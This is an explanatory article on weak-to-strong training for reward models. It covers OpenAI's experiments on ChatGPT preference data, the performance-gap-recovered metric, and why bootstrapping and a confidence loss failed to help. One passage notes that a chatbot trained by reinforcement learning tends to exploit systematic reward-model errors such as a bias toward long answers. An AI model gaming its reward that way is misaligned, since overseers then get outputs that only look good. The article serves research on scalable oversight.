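# Why weak-to-strong training recovers so little on reward models, and what has been tried

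## What is weak-to-strong training, and how is it applied to a reward model?

In weak-to-strong training, a large, capable model learns a task from labels produced by a smaller, less capable one. A team at OpenAI introduced this experimental set-up in December 2023 to study how people might supervise future AI systems. People supervise today's systems partly by judging their answers, which works as long as they can tell a good answer from a bad one. Future systems may produce work that no person can reliably check, such as a million lines of intricate code. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the future system. They measured how far the large model closed the gap between the small model's performance and the performance the large model reaches when trained on correct labels.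 It closed much of this gap on standard language benchmarks, but only about a tenth of it when the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer.

Training one model on another's outputs is an older technique, but researchers have mostly used it with a teacher at least as capable as the student. In weak-to-strong training, the teacher is weaker than the student, often by several orders of magnitude in computing power.

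### Reward models and preference pairs

The preference task comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the original ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements of its answers and use them to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and gives higher scores to the sort of answer people prefer. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score better. Developers now combine RLHF with other training methods. For mathematics and other work that a program can check, they increasingly reward correct results directly. They still use reward models for work that a program can't check and whose quality is a matter of judgement.

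Human judgement also enters the process through the reward model. People compare a limited number of answers, and the reward model then scores all the others. If the people cannot judge the answers well, their mistakes go into the reward model and then into the system that learns from it. A test of weak supervision on reward models therefore bears directly on the original worry.

The training data consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt, two candidate answers, and a label for the one that a person preferred. In OpenAI's data, the label is 1 if the person chose answer 2 and 0 if the person chose answer 1. Researchers call these human labels "ground truth" or "true labels", but they only record what some person chose. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that two reasonable annotators may disagree about a pair, and that a labeller may reward a confident tone in a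 wrong answer. Where careful people would disagree, no reward model can predict the label reliably, so even a very good one will fall well short of 100% accuracy.

To connect scores with choices, most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Write r₁ and r₂ for the scores of the two answers. Then

P(answer 2 preferred) = σ(r₂ − r₁), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

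The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a reward model gives answer 1 a score of 0.50 and answer 2 a score of 1.35. The difference is 0.85, and σ(0.85) = 1 / (1 + 0.427), or about 0.70. The model predicts that a person would choose answer 2 about seven times in ten. Scores of 10.50 and 11.35 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. Equal scores give each answer a probability of 0.50.

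In ordinary training on human labels, the loss (the quantity training minimizes) for each pair is −log σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected answer). In the example, the loss is about 0.36 if the person chose answer 2 and about 1.20 if they chose answer 1. Training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected answer's.

A reward model is usually built from a language model. OpenAI's team replaced the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number, the score. They kept the other layers from pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, so the reward model starts with whatever it learned there about helpful, accurate or evasive answers.

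A reward model's quality can be measured by its accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) offers some theoretical support for looking only at the order of the scores. It argues that a reward model needs to rank answers correctly but need not get the size of the true reward right. Burns and colleagues took accuracy as their target and left out the reinforcement learning step. They left to future work whether a reward model with good accuracy would remain reliable when used to train another model.

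### The three training runs

The experiment needs a small pretrained model, a large pretrained model and a set of preference pairs, which Burns and colleagues divided into halves.

The small model learns from the human labels on one half of the pairs, as described above. It is now the weak supervisor, and its accuracy on separate test pairs is the weak performance. It makes mistakes because it is small, not because it was deliberately made worse.

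The researchers then withhold the human labels for the remaining half and have the weak supervisor label those pairs instead. Because the supervisor hasn't trained on these pairs, it has to apply what it learned from the first half. A model can partly memorise the pairs it trained on, and its labels for those pairs would pass some of the human answers on to the student.

The supervisor's labels are soft, meaning that each one is a probability rather than a choice of one answer. If the supervisor scores the two answers 0.50 and 1.35, the label is 0.70 in favour of answer 2. Soft labels preserve the supervisor's uncertainty, which affects how much the student learns from each pair. If the student initially scores both answers equally, a label of 0.51 barely changes it, while a label of 0.98 produces a large update.

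The large model, or strong student, trains on these soft labels alone. Let q be the weak supervisor's probability that answer 2 is the better one, and p the student's own probability, worked out from its two scores with the same sigmoid formula. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, write out the loss for one pair, following the OpenAI set-up, as

loss = −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)].

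This is the cross-entropy between the two predictions, and training averages it over all the pairs. When q is 1 or 0, it reduces to the ordinary reward-model loss.

Suppose q = 0.70 for a pair. If the student also predicts 0.70, the loss is 0.61, the lowest possible for this pair. If the student is surer that answer 2 is better and predicts 0.90, the loss rises to 0.76. If it favours answer 1 and predicts 0.30, the loss is 0.95. The calculation doesn't use the human label, so the student's loss for favouring answer 1 is the same whether or not answer 1 is better. For each pair, the loss is lowest when the student's prediction matches the supervisor's. Training with this loss alone is called naive finetuning.

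For the last run, the researchers start again from the same large pretrained model and train it on human labels. The result is the strong ceiling, which gives the experiment an upper reference point. Burns and colleagues informally describe it as representing everything the strong model knows about the task. This run is possible because people can still judge the answers, but it would not be possible in the situation the researchers are worried about, where nobody could supply the true labels.

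### Why a student might beat its teacher, and why it might not

The student trains to match its supervisor's predictions, mistakes included, so on its face the procedure should produce a copy of the supervisor. Burns and colleagues accept that with unlimited data, naively fitting the weak labels should lead to perfect imitation, making the student exactly as accurate as its supervisor.

Pretraining is the reason to hope that the student will do more than imitate its supervisor. A model that can write complicated code has probably also learned a good deal about whether code does what the user asked for. The supervisor then only has to indicate which task is wanted, not teach it, and labels that are right more often than not may be enough for that. This is usually called elicitation, as opposed to imitation. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a blog post that accompanied the paper,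 frames the question as whether the student will follow the supervisor's underlying intent even on hard examples where the supervisor's labels are incomplete or flawed.

Whether the student outperforms its supervisor depends in part on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) derived an error bound for the student in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The intuition is that the student does better than the supervisor when it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes without making additional errors. For example, if a small reward model always favours the longer answer, a large model could easily learn that simple rule from the labels. Mistakes that follow no rule the student can easily represent are much harder to copy, so the student is more likely to ignore them.

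Theorists have also tried to describe how elicitation would work. In one of the simplified settings in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025), the student learns the easy features of a task from its teacher and draws on its own broader pretraining for the hard ones, which the teacher cannot capture. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) works out a version for reward models. It assumes that, after pretraining, the strong network represents each task in a small region of its internal space, but that the exact direction within that region that matters for the reward is still undetermined. It proves that training on a weak model's scores can find that direction. The proof concerns two-layer networks, and the strong model generates its own training examples, nearly all of them about the right task, which makes learning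 easier for the student than in OpenAI's set-up. The proof shows that elicitation is a coherent mechanism, but not that large language models work this way.

A student can beat its teacher without having any latent knowledge to draw out. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a teacher and a student that are both linear regressions with the same capacity and training rule. The student still does better than the teacher when the number of teacher-labelled examples falls in an intermediate range, because the limited data filters out part of the teacher's error. With too few examples the student gets too little signal, and with too many it takes on the teacher's noise. A small improvement over the teacher therefore does not show that training drew out latent knowledge, though a large one, close to the ceiling, would be much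 stronger evidence.

### Performance gap recovered

To compare tasks and model sizes, Burns and colleagues put the three accuracies into one number, the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − weak accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − weak accuracy).

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 65% of test pairs right, the student 66% and the ceiling 75%. (These figures are invented.) The student has gained 1 point out of a possible 10, so PGR is 0.10.

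Out of 1,000 test pairs, the supervisor is right on 650, the student on 660 and the ceiling model on 750. The large model was capable of getting 100 more pairs right than its supervisor, and training on weak labels produced a net gain of 10. PGR is the same whether the student corrected 40 of the supervisor's mistakes and made 30 new ones, or corrected 10 and otherwise copied the supervisor.

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it matched the ceiling. PGR is negative if the student does worse than the supervisor, and above 1 if it beats the ceiling. Because PGR is a ratio, it depends as much on the gap between supervisor and ceiling as on the student's gain. If the ceiling in the example had been 67%, the same one-point improvement would have produced a PGR of 0.50. Le and colleagues caution that PGR can become extreme when the gap is small.

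### Where the analogy breaks down

OpenAI's researchers named two remaining differences between a small model supervising a large one and a person supervising a superhuman system, and they expect both to make current results look better than they should.

One difference between the experiment and the future problem it stands in for is called imitation saliency. A future system trained on an enormous amount of human writing will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say. If people supply its training labels, it could easily learn to predict what the labeller would say, and it may do that instead of using its own better judgement. Today's large models have had no comparable practice in predicting the errors of small models, so imitation may be easier to avoid in the experiment than it would be with human labels. Small models may also make different kinds of mistakes than people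 do.

The other difference is pretraining leakage. The large models in these experiments trained on text by people who could already do the tasks, and that text may contain the tasks in some form, such as questions and answers on an online forum. Some of the ability that the weak labels appear to elicit may therefore be ability the model has already seen demonstrated. Knowledge beyond the human level would have no such examples, so a model might have acquired it only indirectly, and it could be harder to elicit.

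Burns and colleagues ran one small check on leakage, using images. Their weak supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier, with an accuracy of 56.6%. Their students were classifiers built on top of DINO models, which learn from pictures without category labels. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, and a stronger one reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, which gives PGRs of 0.58 and 0.42. Some elicitation evidently works without labelled examples in pretraining, at least for recognising objects. For human preferences between chatbot answers, leakage should if anything favour the student, because web text contains many examples of people telling each other which answer was useful. Neither difference, then, obviously explains a poor result on reward models.

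## What did OpenAI find when it tried this on ChatGPT preference data?

Burns and colleagues naively finetuned strong students on weak supervisors' labels for ChatGPT preference data, and the students ended up only slightly more accurate than their supervisors. They usually recovered about 10% of the performance gap, and almost never more than 20%. On language benchmarks, large students trained the same way often recovered more than half of the gap. Burns and colleagues published these results in December 2023 and presented a revised version at ICML in 2024.

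The paper reports 30% to 40% recovery for reward models in runs that added both generative finetuning (further next-word training on the text of the preference data) and ground-truth early stopping, which relies on true labels that nobody would have in real use. Several online summaries give 20% to 40% for reward models, a range the paper does not support for naive finetuning.

### Models, data and training

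The experiment used models from the GPT-4 family, which share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data but differ in size. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. A "GPT-2-level supervisor" in the paper is a small model from this family with roughly GPT-2's ability, since the family doesn't include GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

All of these were base models, which have only been pretrained. Using a finished chatbot as the student would compromise a test on preferences, because RLHF would already have taught it a lot about which answers people like.

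The preference pairs came from a mixture of datasets that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Each prompt is a conversation that ends with a user message.

The researchers initialized the scoring layer with the weights that the original final layer used to predict one arbitrary token (a word or piece of a word), so before training the score was unrelated to answer quality. The model scored each answer in a separate forward pass (one run of the text through the network), so its input never contained both answers.

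Each model trained for one epoch, a single pass through its half of the data, in batches of 220 comparisons. The researchers did not use early stopping on this task, so every run continued to the end of the data, even when the student's accuracy on true labels had already started to fall.

### How small the gains were

In the conference version, the axis on the chart of reward model accuracy runs only from 60% to 72%, which covers everything from the smallest supervisors to the largest models trained on human labels. Burns and colleagues therefore had at most about 12 percentage points to recover on this task, and a tenth of that is 12 more correct answers in every 1,000 pairs. Even the best reward models trained on human labels disagreed with the human choice on more than a quarter of the pairs.

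Making the student larger did not help much. PGR stayed roughly constant as the difference in size between supervisor and student grew. Because a larger student has a higher ceiling, a constant PGR leaves it further below that ceiling. As a made-up example, suppose a supervisor gets 62% right, one student has a ceiling of 66% and a larger student has a ceiling of 70%. At a PGR of 0.10, the first student reaches 62.4% and the second 62.8%. The larger student's ceiling is 4 points higher, but its accuracy is only 0.4 points higher. In a talk that OpenAI posted in February 2024, Burns and colleagues described the accuracy curves as looking "quite flat", though not exactly flat, and called the reward modelling results "our worst results across the board".

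Using a supervisor closer in strength to the student did not help much either. PGR did not exceed about 20% even when the difference in compute between the two models was relatively small.

Students beat their supervisors on all three kinds of task, including reward modeling, for almost all pairs of models. The reward modeling result counts as a failure only because the students did not show the large improvement the same models showed when trained on human labels.

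The researchers also measured agreement, the share of test examples on which student and supervisor give the same answer. A student that always gave the true label would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor is right. Agreement was high on all the tasks, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students had learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. Larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller ones did, on reward models as well as on the other tasks.

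Agreement and accuracy together show how often the student was right when it disagreed with its supervisor. When two models disagree about a preference pair, exactly one of them matches the human label. Suppose, for illustration, that a student disagrees with its supervisor on 150 of 1,000 pairs and gets 10 more pairs right overall. It must have been right in 80 of those disagreements and wrong in 70, or right only 53% of the time. The student's better knowledge of preferences may not have shown up in its choices, or the two models may mostly disagree on close calls, where the human label is itself hard to predict.

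### The comparison with language tasks and chess

The language benchmarks were 22 public datasets covering areas such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment. The researchers converted each one into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. Even with very weak supervisors, much larger students recovered more than 20% of the gap. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and was often above 50% for the largest students. In one example from the talk, a GPT-2-level model reaches about 62% with true labels and GPT-4 about 90%. Recovering half of that gap would add 14 points, compared with about one point on preferences.

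In the chess task, the model sees the moves leading up to a position and must write the best next move. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, which is worse than the typical result on reward models. It was above 40% when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student, but for any given supervisor it fell as the student grew.

The chess results also show that a student can beat its supervisor without improving. GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, so a base model can attempt the puzzles without finetuning. In some cases, a student trained by a much weaker supervisor beat that supervisor but did worse than the same model had before finetuning.

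The three tasks differed in more than subject matter:

| | Language benchmarks | Chess puzzles | ChatGPT preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 22 public datasets | One public dataset | Proprietary mixture |
| Output | Yes or no | A move | A score for each answer |
| Weak label | Probability | Supervisor's top move | Probability |
| Epochs | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Batch size | 32 | 32 | 220 |
| Early stopping | Yes, using weak labels | No | No |
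| Naive PGR | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors; often above 50% for the largest students | Near zero to above 40% | About 10%; almost never above 20% |
| PGR as the student grows | Rises | Falls | Roughly constant |

Because of these differences, the contrast may not be due entirely to something special about preferences. Some of the differences, such as early stopping, are probably too small to matter. On the language tasks, stopping at the best step according to true labels raised median PGR by 15 points over training to the end and by 10 points over stopping according to the weak labels, so stopping on weak labels added roughly 5 points. Subtracting those 5 points from the language results would still leave a wide gap between them and the reward model results.

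Student size probably doesn't explain the contrast either. In their main illustration, Burns and colleagues used a GPT-4 student for language and chess but a smaller, GPT-3.5-level student for reward modelling. However, PGR on preferences barely changed with student size, although it rose with size on the language tasks.

The amount of data is harder to dismiss as a cause. A student with unlimited weak labels should learn to imitate its supervisor perfectly, so a larger dataset can lower PGR by itself. The chess students each trained on 50,000 puzzles. Burns and colleagues don't give the number of ChatGPT comparisons, but a batch size of 220 suggests that there were many. The published results can't rule out that some of the shortfall comes from students having more weak labels to imitate.

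The preference figure is also based on less evidence than the language figure. The language figure is a median over 22 datasets, with much better results on some than on others, while the preference figure comes from one mixture of data at one company. A single language dataset picked at random could also have given an unusually bad result. The preference result shows that this data was hard to learn from weak labels with these models and this training procedure, but it is weaker evidence that human preferences in general are hard to learn this way.

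### Does the result mean that RLHF will scale poorly?

Burns and colleagues drew a broad conclusion from these experiments, but they stated it with varying confidence. In the introduction to the 2023 paper, they wrote that naive RLHF "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models without additional work". They used "could" instead of "will likely" in OpenAI's announcement, and "may" in the later conference version. The results section is firmer in both versions of the paper, stating that naively using weak, human-level supervision will be insufficient to align strong, superhuman models.

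The conclusion builds on the worry that the reward model will learn human mistakes. If a strong model trained on faulty labels performs only a little better than its supervisor, the reward model will judge answers only slightly better than people can, however capable the underlying model is. Reinforcement learning would then train the AI system to give answers that look good to a judge of roughly human ability.

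The experiment best supports this argument's claim about scale. On preferences, larger students had higher ceilings but recovered about the same small fraction of the gap, so the amount of unused ability grew with the model. If that pattern continued, reward models built from more capable systems would leave more of those systems' knowledge unused. In the language results, however, PGR improved with student size, so the pessimistic forecast for RLHF depends on the preference data being the better guide. That seems reasonable to us in one respect, because predicting preferences is what a reward model does, but it means the forecast relies heavily on one private dataset.

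The experiment measured the reward models' accuracy but didn't test how well they train a chatbot, so a small gain in accuracy could matter more or less than it appears to. If a reward model's mistakes are random, many of them will cancel out over a long training run, and a model that is right on 65% of pairs could still improve a chatbot. If the mistakes are systematic, such as a preference for long answers, the chatbot will tend to learn to exploit them during reinforcement learning, and the damage could be greater than one would expect from the accuracy alone. In the conference version, Burns and colleagues added that it would be interesting to study directly how well weak reward models can align a chatbot.

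The low PGR does not show that the student learned human preferences faithfully. The true labels in this experiment are human choices, so a student that imitates its supervisor is reproducing a small model's mistakes about those choices. One might still object that imitation is the right goal for preferences, because a superhuman system should learn human preferences as they are and not replace them with a supposedly better set of its own. This objection has more force in the future case. There, the worry is about people who know what outcomes they want but can't tell which of two pieces of work they don't understand would bring them about. The small supervisor is not clearly in that position. It may fail to follow the answers, or it may have a poor grasp of what people value in them, and an accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two.

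Outside researchers can't settle these questions by repeating the original experiment, because the ChatGPT comparisons are proprietary, although OpenAI released code for running weak-to-strong experiments. They can't inspect the pairs that students got wrong, check how often the human labellers agreed with one another, or vary the amount of data. They have had to work with public preference data and other models.

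The conclusion also applies only to naive RLHF. Developers who knew that their labellers were close to guessing would probably change their method, perhaps by helping people judge the answers or by changing how the student learns from unreliable labels. Burns and colleagues tried the second approach. Bootstrapping had worked well on chess and a confidence loss had worked well on the language tasks, but neither improved the result on preferences.

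## Why did bootstrapping and the confidence loss not help?

Both methods try to stop the student from copying its supervisor's mistakes. Bootstrapping puts models of intermediate size between the supervisor and the student, so no model learns from one much weaker than itself. The confidence loss keeps the original supervisor but changes the training target, so the student can keep its own answer when that differs from the label. Burns and colleagues published no figures from their trials of either method on the ChatGPT preference data, so any explanation of why the methods failed there has to rely on results from other tasks.

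### Bootstrapping on chess and on preferences

AI safety researchers proposed bootstrapping some years before the OpenAI experiments. People would first align a model only slightly more capable than themselves, then use that model to help align a smarter one, and so on. In the weak-to-strong set-up, this becomes a chain of training runs involving models M₁ to M₄, ordered from smallest to largest.

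1. M₁ trains on true labels, as in any weak-to-strong run, and then labels a fresh set of examples.
2. M₂ trains on M₁'s labels and labels another fresh set.
3. M₃ trains on M₂'s labels and labels a third set.
4. M₄, the strong student, trains on M₃'s labels.

Only M₁ trains on true labels. The chess runs followed this pattern, with two intermediate sizes and 50,000 new puzzles at each step. Bootstrapping clearly beat naive finetuning, and the largest students gained the most. As the gap between supervisor and student widened, accuracy kept rising with bootstrapping but levelled off with naive finetuning.

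Bootstrapping suits chess because PGR was much higher for small gaps than for large ones. As an invented example, suppose four chess models have accuracy ceilings of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and that PGR is 0.05 for one large step but 0.40 for each small one. A single step from the smallest model to the largest gives a student with 23% accuracy. Three small steps give 28%, then 41%, then 56%. The 56% is probably too optimistic, because the second model, M₂, labels with 28% accuracy rather than its ceiling of 40%, which makes the second step larger than the model sizes suggest.

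In preliminary experiments, Burns and colleagues saw only small improvements from bootstrapping on the language tasks and "no improvements" on reward models. They don't give the model sizes or the number of steps for those trials. Their good bootstrapping results were on chess, which is easy to miss in OpenAI's announcement. There, they wrote that their confidence method did not work on preference data, and then mentioned "signs of life" from other approaches, including bootstrapping.

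Burns and colleagues propose that bootstrapping's small steps help when PGR falls as the gap between supervisor and student widens. PGR fell this way on chess, but it stayed roughly constant on reward models and rose on language tasks. They wrote in 2023 that this explanation made sense intuitively, but called it a conjecture in the conference version.

### Should a constant PGR have produced some gain?

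The explanation is incomplete, because a chain can help even when PGR is the same for small and large gaps. Rearranging the definition of PGR gives

student accuracy = (1 − PGR) × supervisor accuracy + PGR × ceiling accuracy.

At a PGR of 0.10, the student's accuracy is 90% of its supervisor's accuracy plus 10% of its own ceiling. If M₃ is a more accurate supervisor than M₁, M₄ should keep 90% of the difference in accuracy.

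The calculation below is our own, with invented accuracies chosen to resemble the preference task. The four models have ceilings of 65%, 68.3%, 71.7% and 75%, and every step has a PGR of 0.10.

| Step | Supervisor | Student's ceiling | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ to M₂ | 65.0% | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| M₂ to M₃ | 65.3% | 71.7% | 66.0% |
| M₃ to M₄ | 66.0% | 75.0% | 66.9% |
| M₁ directly to M₄ | 65.0% | 75.0% | 66.0% |

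The chain ends at about 66.9%, compared with 66.0% for the direct route. That is about nine more correct answers in every 1,000 pairs, and it raises PGR, measured over the whole distance, from 0.10 to 0.19. A constant PGR therefore explains why bootstrapping would help much less on preferences than on chess, but not why it would fail to help at all.

A preliminary experiment could easily miss a gain this small. Suppose the two versions of M₄ disagree on a tenth of the test pairs. With 5,000 test pairs, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 0.45 points, so the expected gain would be about two standard errors. With 1,000 pairs, it would be one point. Training the same model twice also gives slightly different results, which adds noise. Burns and colleagues don't give the size of the preference test set, but they say in a footnote to another reward model result that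 their evaluations were noisy.

If the gain really was zero, the most likely reason is that the intermediate models passed on M₁'s mistakes. The PGR of about 10% comes from supervisors trained on true labels, but M₂ is trained on M₁'s labels and M₃ on M₂'s. Because M₂ learns to imitate M₁, its labels contain many of M₁'s mistakes. If each model in the chain corrects only the M₁ mistakes it would have corrected with M₁ as its direct supervisor, then in the example M₂ reaches 65.3%, M₃ 65.7% and M₄ 66.0%. M₄ would have reached the same accuracy without the intermediate models.

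Burns and colleagues ran a small synthetic experiment that makes this plausible. They trained linear classifiers on a mid-sized model's internal representation of science questions. Each supervisor could use only some of the features, while the student could use all of them and could therefore reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly. The student barely improved on the supervisor when trained on those answers. When the researchers instead trained it on true labels, randomly flipped to match the supervisor's error rate, it became much more accurate than its training labels.

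They then combined the two kinds of mistake by adding random errors to the labels of one of the limited supervisors. The student reached roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, so it had discarded the random errors and kept the ones it could imitate. In a bootstrapping chain, the first student may remove most of the random errors. The mistakes left in its labels would be ones that a language model can learn, so the next student could learn them too. This is an inference from linear classifiers on one dataset, and it may not carry over to finetuned language models.

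The research group EleutherAI found related evidence in open models. It used a small model, Qwen1.5 0.5B, to supervise a larger one, Llama 3 8B, on public language datasets. Once the student outperformed its supervisor, the team had it relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy of the large model on the improved labels. They did this twice, and performance did not consistently improve on the original student's. If each fresh copy had recovered a fixed share of the remaining gap, the results should have kept rising. A PGR measured with an ordinary weak supervisor may therefore poorly predict the results of training on another student's labels. The comparison with bootstrapping is loose, because the model was the same size in every round.

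Inherited mistakes don't always stop bootstrapping from helping, since the chess students inherited mistakes too and still benefited. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) found in *Super(ficial)-alignment* that bootstrapping through an intermediate model also raised accuracy on a public set of harmlessness preferences, though they trained the language model on the preferences directly instead of training a reward model.

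A longer chain would separate the two accounts more clearly. With ten equal steps from 65% to 75% and a constant PGR of 0.10, the last student would reach about 69.1%, more than 3 points above the direct route, and noise could not easily hide a gain of that size. If the models were mostly passing on M₁'s mistakes, ten steps would do little better than one. Long chains also risk model collapse, in which models degrade after repeated training on other models' output. The conference version raises this risk as a subject for future work.

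### How the confidence loss works

The confidence loss adds a term that rewards the student for holding to its own predictions. As before, let q be the supervisor's probability that answer 2 is better and p the student's. On a language task, they would be the probabilities that the answer to a question is yes. The loss for one example is

loss = (1 − α) × CE(p, q) + α × CE(p, h),

where CE is the cross-entropy used in naive finetuning and h is the student's own prediction turned into a plain choice. This "hardened" prediction is 1 if p is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. The weight α sets how much the student's own choice counts.

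The researchers set t to the median of the student's predictions in each batch, so that half the examples get an h of 1. This suits balanced data, in which each answer is correct half the time. They started α at 0 and raised it steadily over the first 20% of training, to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The student therefore starts with the weak labels alone, so it can learn the task before it also trains on its own predictions.

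The same loss can be written as ordinary cross-entropy against a mixed target:

target = (1 − α) × q + α × h.

Suppose the weak label is 0.7, the student's prediction is 0.4, α is 0.75 and the threshold is 0.5. The prediction is below the threshold, so h is 0 and the target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175. Naive finetuning would have pulled the prediction up towards 0.7 and the supervisor's choice. The confidence loss pulls it down towards 0.175, which reinforces the student's original choice. With α at 0.5, the target would be 0.35, close to the student's original prediction.

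With the threshold at 0.5, a weak label can't make the target favour the answer the student rejects once α has passed 0.5. If the student favours answer 2, the target probability for answer 2 is at least α, even when the supervisor gives answer 1 a probability of 1. For the largest students, α passes 0.5 about 13% of the way through training. After that, a weak label can only make the student more or less confident in its choice on that pair. Training on other pairs can still change how the student judges answers in general, but its early choices have a large influence.

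This worked very well on many of the language tasks. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. In the earlier example, with a supervisor at 62% and a ceiling of 90%, that would raise the student's accuracy from 69% to about 84%.

How much the confidence loss helped depended on the models and the data. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than naive finetuning. It also helped little, or did harm, when the supervisor and student were close in size, and on datasets where larger models did worse even with true labels.

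Where the confidence loss helped, it seems to have worked for the intended reason. Students agreed with their supervisors less often, and most of the drop came on examples where the supervisor was wrong. In a handful of the most successful cases, the student matched the true labels more often than it matched its supervisor, although it had never trained on a true label. Students also overfitted less. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, choosing the stopping point by true labels instead of weak labels raised PGR by about 15 points with naive training, but by only about 5 points with the confidence loss.

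### Why it may not have worked on preferences

In OpenAI's announcement, Burns and colleagues wrote that the method "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data". They gave no accuracy, PGR, model sizes or value of α, so it isn't clear whether the confidence loss left the result unchanged or made it worse. Le and colleagues later tried the confidence loss on public preference datasets, where it performed much like naive finetuning. The explanations below are our own, except where we name a source.

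**The student's disagreements may not have been good enough.** The confidence loss strengthens the student's choices, so it helps only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with its supervisor. In the earlier language example, the supervisor scored 62% and the naive student 69%. If the two disagree on 200 of 1,000 questions, the student must be right on 135 of them and wrong on 65, a success rate of about two-thirds. In the earlier preference example, a student that gained one point was right in only 53% of its disagreements, which is barely better than chance.

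The reward model's starting point could make this worse. Its first scores were unrelated to answer quality, so whatever it had learned about preferences by the end of the warm-up came through training on weak labels. On the language tasks, by contrast, the researchers started the output layer from the weights for the tokens "0" and "1", which had some connection to the labels. If the preference student was still close to a copy of its supervisor when α reached its maximum, the confidence loss would mainly have reinforced the copy.

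**Preference data probably contains many near-ties.** Suppose the weak label is 0.5, meaning the supervisor favours neither answer, and the student predicts 0.52. With α at 0.75 and the threshold at 0.5, the confidence loss sets the target at 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.875. If the student had predicted 0.48, the target would have been 0.125. This tiny difference in prediction could come from almost anything in the two answers, yet it decides which one the student is trained to prefer strongly. Naive finetuning would have left the student near 0.5 in both cases.

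Weak labels are uncertain on both the language tasks and the ChatGPT data, because small supervisors do badly on both, but a stronger model could do much better on the language tasks. When the ceiling is about 90%, a good student should be confident about most questions, and the confidence loss moves it in that direction. On the ChatGPT data, the ceiling was below 75%, so even the best reward models, if their probabilities were accurate, would have given their preferred answer a probability below 0.75 on average. The confidence loss pushes a student well past that, often on pairs where people might disagree.

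Overconfidence doesn't reduce accuracy by itself, because accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher score. Near-ties would reduce accuracy only if the student learned something misleading from the accidental features that decided them and applied it to other pairs. That may have happened, but nobody has shown it on this data.

**The students may have been too small.** Burns and colleagues kept GPT-4 out of their experiments while they were developing methods, so a preliminary trial on preferences probably used smaller students. On the language tasks, the confidence loss helped only the larger students. EleutherAI's results with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and an 8-billion-parameter student fit this pattern. The confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of 21 language datasets, but the average gain was not statistically convincing (p = 0.135 in one test and 0.079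 in another). EleutherAI estimated that its models were in the size range where OpenAI had also seen little effect. Student size might therefore partly explain the failure on preferences, but it wouldn't explain why naive finetuning also did so badly.

**The supervisor's mistakes may have been too easy to copy.** Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case on language tasks. They added a sentence stating the weak supervisor's answer to every prompt, so the student could match its training labels just by reading the prompt. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to almost exactly zero with naive finetuning, and from around 0.8 to about 0.05 with the confidence loss. The confidence loss can therefore fail almost completely when the supervisor is trivial to imitate.

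A milder effect might occur with preferences, for example if small reward models judge mostly by length or tone. In another test, the researchers gave the student wrong labels on the longest prompts in a dataset, and it learned those mistakes much faster than a real weak model's mistakes. But on the ChatGPT data, too, larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller ones did, which would be unexpected if copying had become trivial.

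Class imbalance is a less likely cause. Burns and colleagues saw confidence losses fail when one label was much more common than the other, or when they left out the balancing step. In a preference pair, however, the order of the answers is arbitrary. Swapping them turns a label of 0.7 into 0.3, and the reward model's prediction changes in the same way because it scores each answer separately. Randomizing the order is therefore enough to balance the labels. The researchers don't say whether they did this, but they already knew about the problem and could have fixed it easily.

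### The other methods that Burns and colleagues tried

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues list further attempts to improve on naive finetuning. Most limit how far the student can move from what it learned in pretraining, or reduce the influence of wrong labels. The main ones are below, with the tasks the researchers name.

| Method | How it might help | Tasks named | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, which restricts finetuning to a small set of changes in each layer | Limits how closely the student can fit the weak labels | None | No improvement, at any setting tried |
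| Stronger weight decay, and dropout | Discourages close fitting of the weak labels | None | No significant improvement |
| Training a linear classifier on the frozen student, then finetuning all layers | Protects what the student learned in pretraining | None | No improvement |
| A loss designed for noisy labels | Reduces the effect of wrong labels | None | No improvement |
| Random noise added to the weak labels | Makes the supervisor harder to imitate | None | Less imitation, but no better performance |
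| Averaging the student's weights over the course of training | Smooths out changes late in training | None | No improvement |
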